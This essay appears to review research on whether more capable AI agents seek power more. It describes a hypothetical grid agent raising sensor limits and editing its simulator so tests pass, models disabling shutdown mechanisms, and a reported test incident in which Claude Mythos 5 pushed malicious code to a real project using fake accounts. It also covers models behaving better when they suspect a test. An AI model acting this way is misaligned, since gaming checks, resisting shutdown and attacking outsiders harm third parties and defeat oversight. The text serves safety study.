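The best level of optimization depends on how rare the loophole is in ordinary behavior. If one policy in a trillion used it, λ could rise to about 2.3 and the expected true reward would reach 0.58. If one in a hundred did, almost no amount of optimization would help. The developer would need to know how rare the loophole is to choose λ well, but ordinary testing is unlikely to find something that happens once in a million tries.

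Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the limit on information, some proxy and some λ above 0 beat the contemporary value, provided that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. Their proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. With this proxy, raising λ slightly above 0 increases the true reward at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies vary in true value.

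The gain that the theorem guarantees can be tiny, and a developer's actual proxy may be worse than the one in the proof. The theorem also doesn't establish where the safe range ends.

### Harm without seeking power

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern agents that keep their options open, and it takes a further argument to show that this hurts anyone. Marklund and colleagues start from the harm. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to avoid damage when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent raises the limits on the readings and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, although the agent has not acquired resources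 or resisted shutdown.

Preventing power-seeking would therefore not be enough to prevent catastrophe. But the agent in the example already has power, because the operators gave it control of the grid's software. An agent with less access would have to gain more before it could do comparable damage, so the arguments about power-seeking would apply to it.

### Does the objective have to be fixed?

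A safe proxy takes so much information to specify mostly because the designer must fix it in advance. In the numerical example, the designer has to prepare for a million groups of outcomes, only one of which will matter. If the agent first found out which group was attainable and then asked the designer about it, 8.5 bits would be enough instead of 8.5 million.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that agents keep learning what people want by getting feedback as they act, asking about outcomes they are unsure of, and observing the world. They do not determine when such learning would prevent catastrophe. People would have to recognize a bad outcome before it happened, which would be hard if the agent's plan were too complex for them to follow. An agent that maximized its current proxy might also have a reason to prevent people from changing that proxy.

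The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. But people's preferences are correlated, and someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known categories, where all outcomes in a category have the same reward and rewards are independent between categories. They argue that this may not help much, because if one outcome in a category is unattainable, similar ones probably are too.

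That is plausible for narrow categories but much less so for broad ones. "The grid keeps working much as it does today" covers very many outcomes, and a capable agent could almost always bring about one of them. If people's preferences depended mainly on such broad categories, p would be close to 1 and a safe proxy might need very few bits. A central question for this theorem is therefore how well an AI system can generalize from what people have told it.

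The theorem describes an agent that explicitly maximizes its proxy while it operates. Developers usually stop training a model early and deploy it with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model isn't explicitly optimizing an objective when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave that case to future work.

### Is random behavior safe?

Whether random behavior is harmless depends on the environment, and the theorem doesn't prove that it is. Marklund and colleagues describe environments where they expect it to be. Random behavior is probably harmless in a coding agent whose changes need approval, since the agent would need considerable skill even to get a change accepted. But an agent with direct control of an aircraft would probably crash it by acting at random. Such an agent would be dangerous at low capability, perhaps safe at moderate capability,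 and dangerous again at very high capability.

Weak AI systems also don't behave at random. They have learned a lot about the world from training, so they can do harm that an untrained network couldn't. The contemporary value is therefore little evidence of how safe they are.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replace both of their earlier reference values. The new upper value, called the baseline value, is the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent. They point out that random actions could radically change some environments for the worse, so a randomly acting agent is a poor standard.

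The new lower value, called the orthogonal value, is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to people's preferences and very simple to describe. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, such a course of events could rearrange the blocks at random at every step. This would destroy any city the players had built, but they would still prefer it to a world full of things they hate. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if the agent destroys at least that share of the difference between the two values.

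Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid where people have moved close to a square they like and keep moving closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the position people have already reached and 3.7 from expected progress. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that reduced the total to 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5, while one that slowed progress slightly would only be harmful.

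The old definition relied on what a very capable agent with an unrelated goal would do. Marklund and colleagues now consider this a problem because the agent's behavior depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. Under the new definition, whether such an agent causes a catastrophe is a separate question that can be investigated. The new paper doesn't prove that catastrophe begins above some capability level, so the evidence for a threshold still depends on the earlier theorems and their assumptions.

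### How far more data moves the limit

Later experiments with language models confirm that optimization helps only up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used in place of the true reward.

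Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much further developers can safely optimize if they collect more data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain over the original model is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between answers in the data, and p is now the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, this limit stops rising, and further optimization risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

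If every answer is relevant, a thousand comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7.6 and a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. A million comparisons support a KL divergence of about 14.5 and a gain of at most 5.4 standard deviations, so a thousand times as much data less than doubles the useful amount of optimization. Experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

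This model has no catastrophe, however. An agent with a useless proxy gives an average answer, the same as it would have given without optimization. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the same agent does far worse than one that acts at random, because they assume ordinary behavior leads to much better outcomes than a random choice among everything a capable agent could bring about. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that can reshape the world, but much less so for a chatbot choosing among answers it might have given anyway.

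## What tests of AI systems show as capability and task length grow

If power would serve an agent's goal, the agent should seek power more often when it is more capable or its goal lasts longer. We can call this the amplifier claim, because capability and planning horizon would amplify an incentive that already exists. Researchers can test it on language models, which come in many sizes and improve every few months.

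A fair test would compare models that differ only in capability, such as several sizes of one model with the same training. Each would face the same situation and prompt, and would have to work out that power would help without being told. To test the effect of planning horizon, researchers would use the same model and change how long its goal lasts.

Researchers would also need to measure ability separately from propensity, because a more capable model can succeed more often without trying more often. Suppose a small model disables its monitor in 2% of runs and a large one in 20%. If researchers then order both models to disable the monitor, and the small one succeeds 4% of the time and the large one 40%, both may have tried in about half of the original runs.

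None of the main studies meets all of these conditions. The easiest design compares models released at different times, but developers usually change a model's safety training along with its capability. Newer models may also be better at recognizing tests. Some prompts tell the model to put its objective first, so the result partly measures obedience. Hardly any studies have varied the planning horizon while keeping the rest fixed. The MONA experiments did this for the training horizon, but they didn't measure resistance to shutdown.

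### Random errors and consistent ones

An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal makes the same kind of mistake every time, while a "hot mess" fails differently on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve and tasks get longer. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

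Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten coding tasks many times, and we score a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The first agent always fails one task and never fails the others. All of its error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second agent fails each task in one out of ten attempts. Its overall failure rate is the same, but on each task its bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so its incoherence is 90%.

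Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

In every setting, incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more consistent and sometimes less so, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell faster than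 variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The results count against a simple version of the amplifier claim, that more capable systems are always more consistent, but they are much weaker evidence that capable systems won't seek power.

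One problem with incoherence as a measure is that it is variance's share of total error, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.10, incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, even though total error falls from 0.50 to 0.15. A model's ability to complete a long plan depends on its total error.

Rare but deliberate acts also count as incoherent. If an agent carefully sabotages its monitor in one run out of a hundred, its incoherence by the calculation above is 99%.

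It is also unclear whether long reasoning causes the inconsistency, since a model may think for longer because a question has confused it. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were still more incoherent, with similar accuracy. They also ran something closer to a true experiment by setting the reasoning budget themselves. But with a larger budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

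Averaging several of o4-mini's answers helped more, reducing the variance in proportion to the number of answers and leaving the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't combine actions in the world this way, because it can't undo them and try again. It could still compare several proposed actions before taking one.

The tasks had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives fitted them well. They worry that if developers specified an objective badly, that mistake would cause most of the error as models improve. The reward over-optimization experiments already show this kind of damage.

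### Prompts that supply the goal

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, relates more directly to power, with 76 written scenarios about behaviors such as evading shutdown, avoiding monitors, gaining extra permissions and self-copying. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave them to versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

He added one of two short endings to each prompt. One encouraged the model to complete its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent and accept overrides, and not to deceive, copy itself or resist shutdown. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed a power-seeking step.

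| Qwen3 version | Power-seeking answers, encouraging ending | Power-seeking answers, discouraging ending | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 4 billion | 66% | 24% | 42 |
| Base, 30 billion | 60% | 25% | 35 |
| Instruct, 4 billion | 72% | 4% | 68 |
| Instruct, 30 billion | 82% | 3% | 79 |
| Thinking, 4 billion | 82% | 10% | 72 |
| Thinking, 30 billion | 73% | 4% | 69 |

Base models have only learned to predict text. Instruct models have also learned to follow instructions, and Thinking models to reason at length before they answer.

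The wording of the prompt had a far larger effect than model size. With the encouraging ending, the larger model gave more power-seeking answers than the smaller one in the Instruct version and fewer in the other two. With the discouraging ending, the larger Instruct and Thinking models gave slightly fewer, but the Instruct figures are consistent with a difference of one answer, with two out of 71 for the larger model and three for the smaller. Hoscilowicz advises against reading much into differences of a few percentage points.

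The design is good in one respect, because the prompts are the same for both sizes and the training is similar. But every prompt pushed the model one way or the other, so the results don't show what it would have done without encouragement. The models also only had to write an answer, which involved no difficult plan and no risk of failure. The study therefore can't show whether capability amplifies an incentive. It is evidence against the idea that models in this range become harder to steer as they grow. Alparslan and colleagues found that instrumental reasoning fell late in reinforcement learning, which is also evidence against a simple upward trend.

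In 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, a model worked through simple problems on a computer and learned partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some cases, they did so up to 97% of the time.

These models may have resisted because shutdown would have stopped them from finishing, as instrumental convergence predicts. But their instructions to finish the problems and to allow shutdown also seemed to conflict. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that OpenAI's o3 stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown came first. Reinforcement learning may also have rewarded the models for getting around obstacles to finishing tasks, in which case resistance was a learned habit.

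Palisade's results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, including how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake. The models Palisade tested also came from several companies and differed in much more than capability, so the tests can't settle the amplifier claim. They do show that models can interfere with shutdown to finish a very short task.

### An attack on a real software project

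In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went much further during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The test was a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking by Anthropic's released models were off.

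After its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 searched the code-sharing site GitHub and chose a real project to use as a way in. It submitted a malicious code change and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

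The news site Forkast reports that the institute ran 122 tests on seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 tests, and the other six models did so in 1 of their 79.

Control over a stranger's software is a form of power. Here it would have served a goal that ended with the exercise, so Mythos 5 did not need long-term ambitions to seek it. A model with low ability could not have made the attempt, which required finding a suitable project, writing a convincing contribution and running several false identities.

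### Statements and behavior in the replays

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for UK AISI in a simulator with no internet access. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers stopped the replay just before the attack and edited this summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue the task in some runs and asked it about the situation in others.

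With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

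This bears on Thorstad's argument that capable systems understand what people want. Like GPT-4o in his example, Mythos 5 gave the right answer in conversation. It understood the limits of the exercise well enough to explain them, but it did not act on that understanding during a difficult task.

During the attack, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument for this conclusion. The most common was that the project contained a file for Anthropic's coding assistant, although many human programmers have such a file. This argument appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers when they asked whether the maintainer was real. In 12% of answers, Mythos 5 took the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although it really was 2026.

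All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking was therefore acceptable. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored reasoning toward whatever conclusion let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they lack details of the training. If they are right, the attack combined a reasoning habit learned in training with the planning skill needed to act on it.

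The replays also provide some evidence about task length. The researchers took the runs with 16 additions and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step. The further it was into the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models worked for longer, but here the answers shifted consistently toward one error, which favored the attack.

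### Eight models in the same scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise named an authorized target and began with a summary of failed attempts to break into it. The researchers counted how often a model went on to try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model didn't try, they looked at why it stopped.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in the model's reasoning |
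|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

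More capable models attacked more often, both among the three OpenAI models and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. This is the most direct evidence for the amplifier claim from tests of language models. The models' reasoning suggests how capability might have this effect. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on the attack because it couldn't get an email account or pass GitHub's test for blocking automated users. A model that stops for such reasons may go further once it can overcome the obstacles, even if its goal stays the same.

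Models can therefore have a 0% rate for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked impractical, while Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack out of bounds. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's motives might attack often. However, these reasons are only a rough substitute for measuring ability separately, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its behavior.

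Both upward trends are also less certain than they look. Opus 4.8 reasoned for so long that it hit the length limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate could be higher than 8%. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it treated them as real. Without Astra, the OpenAI trend is a rise from no attacks to about 35 in 500 runs. The models also differ in their training, so capability may not have caused either trend.

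### Better training or better test recognition?

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked in at most 1% of runs. This counts against any version of the amplifier claim in which capability alone determines how often a model seeks power. The drop is consistent with a weaker version, in which capability amplifies whatever goals a model has, if the newer models have better goals.

But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Even when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test only 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK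 AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can look safer in testing than it is in use. For example, one hypothetical model might attack in 1% of runs, whether or not it suspects a test. Another might never attack when it suspects a test but attack in 30% of runs when it doesn't. If the second model suspected a test in 97% of test runs, it would attack in 0.03 × 30%, or 0.9%, of them, and testers could hardly tell the two models apart. In ordinary use, where the second model has less reason to suspect a test, it could attack up to 30 times as often as the first.

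A model's awareness that it is in a simulation can also make a test overstate the danger, because the model may do things that it wouldn't do to real people. However, models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 concluded that a real person was simulated, and OpenAI has reported that its models expressed a belief that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use, where they were doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehavior in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated.

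A perfect record in a test of this size doesn't rule out a low rate of attacks. A model with a true rate of 1% would complete 300 independent runs without an attack about 5% of the time. So Opus 5.5's record is barely compatible with a 1% rate, which would produce many attacks if a widely used model often faced such situations.

### How quickly ability is growing

AI systems' capabilities have grown much faster than researchers' ability to measure what the systems tend to do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest 50% time horizons. The longest was about an hour of skilled human work in March 2025, and by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, most of them in software. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year.

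The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value of the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

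Models also do less well on some real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates imply that the 50% time horizon was growing quickly but was still below about four hours in October.

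Although a time horizon measures ability and not motive, it does help to estimate whether a model could carry out a long plan for gaining power. If the chance of failure is the same for each hour of work, as in Ord's analysis, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 240-hour plan with probability

0.5^(240/27) ≈ 0.2%

If the horizon keeps growing at METR's rate for another year, it will reach about 272 hours, and the same plan would succeed about 54% of the time. This assumes that gaining power is like the software tasks in METR's tests and that nobody interferes. Under these assumptions, a plan could go from hopeless to practical between one year's tests and the next.

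The models Hägele and colleagues tested came out when the longest task horizons were around an hour or two. Those models would have failed at almost any elaborate plan, so their inconsistency on hard problems is weak evidence about models that can work for a day.

### Rare incidents and low estimates of risk

Outside tests that offer models a reason to attack, serious incidents seem to be very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and evaluation. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems, and no other cases as severe. The search did not cover UK AISI's test.

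Four in 481 million transcripts is less than one in a hundred million, while Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of the institute's simulated runs. The two figures don't conflict, because the model had no reason to break into anything in most of the transcripts, and the institute built its scenarios to resemble a known incident. The likelihood of an attack depends on the situation as well as the model, so neither figure would apply to a new kind of task.

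The four incidents are also ambiguous evidence about motives. All happened in cybersecurity exercises where Anthropic's partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believed it was in a simulation had some reason to think it was allowed to attack its targets.

UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 for signs that they would sabotage research, and found no cases. It warned, however, that sophisticated models might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might miss this. In the attempt-threshold model, agents with a lot to lose behave this way. A lack of incidents is least reassuring about such agents, because to detect them a test would have to offer what looked like nearly certain success.

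Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument relies partly on the claim that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities. The report's listed limitations include that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely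 on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their judgment fits the amplifier claim because it implies that the same models could be much more dangerous if they were more capable. It doesn't test the claim experimentally, because nobody has made those models more capable while keeping their goals the same. It also applies only to models about as capable as the ones METR considered.
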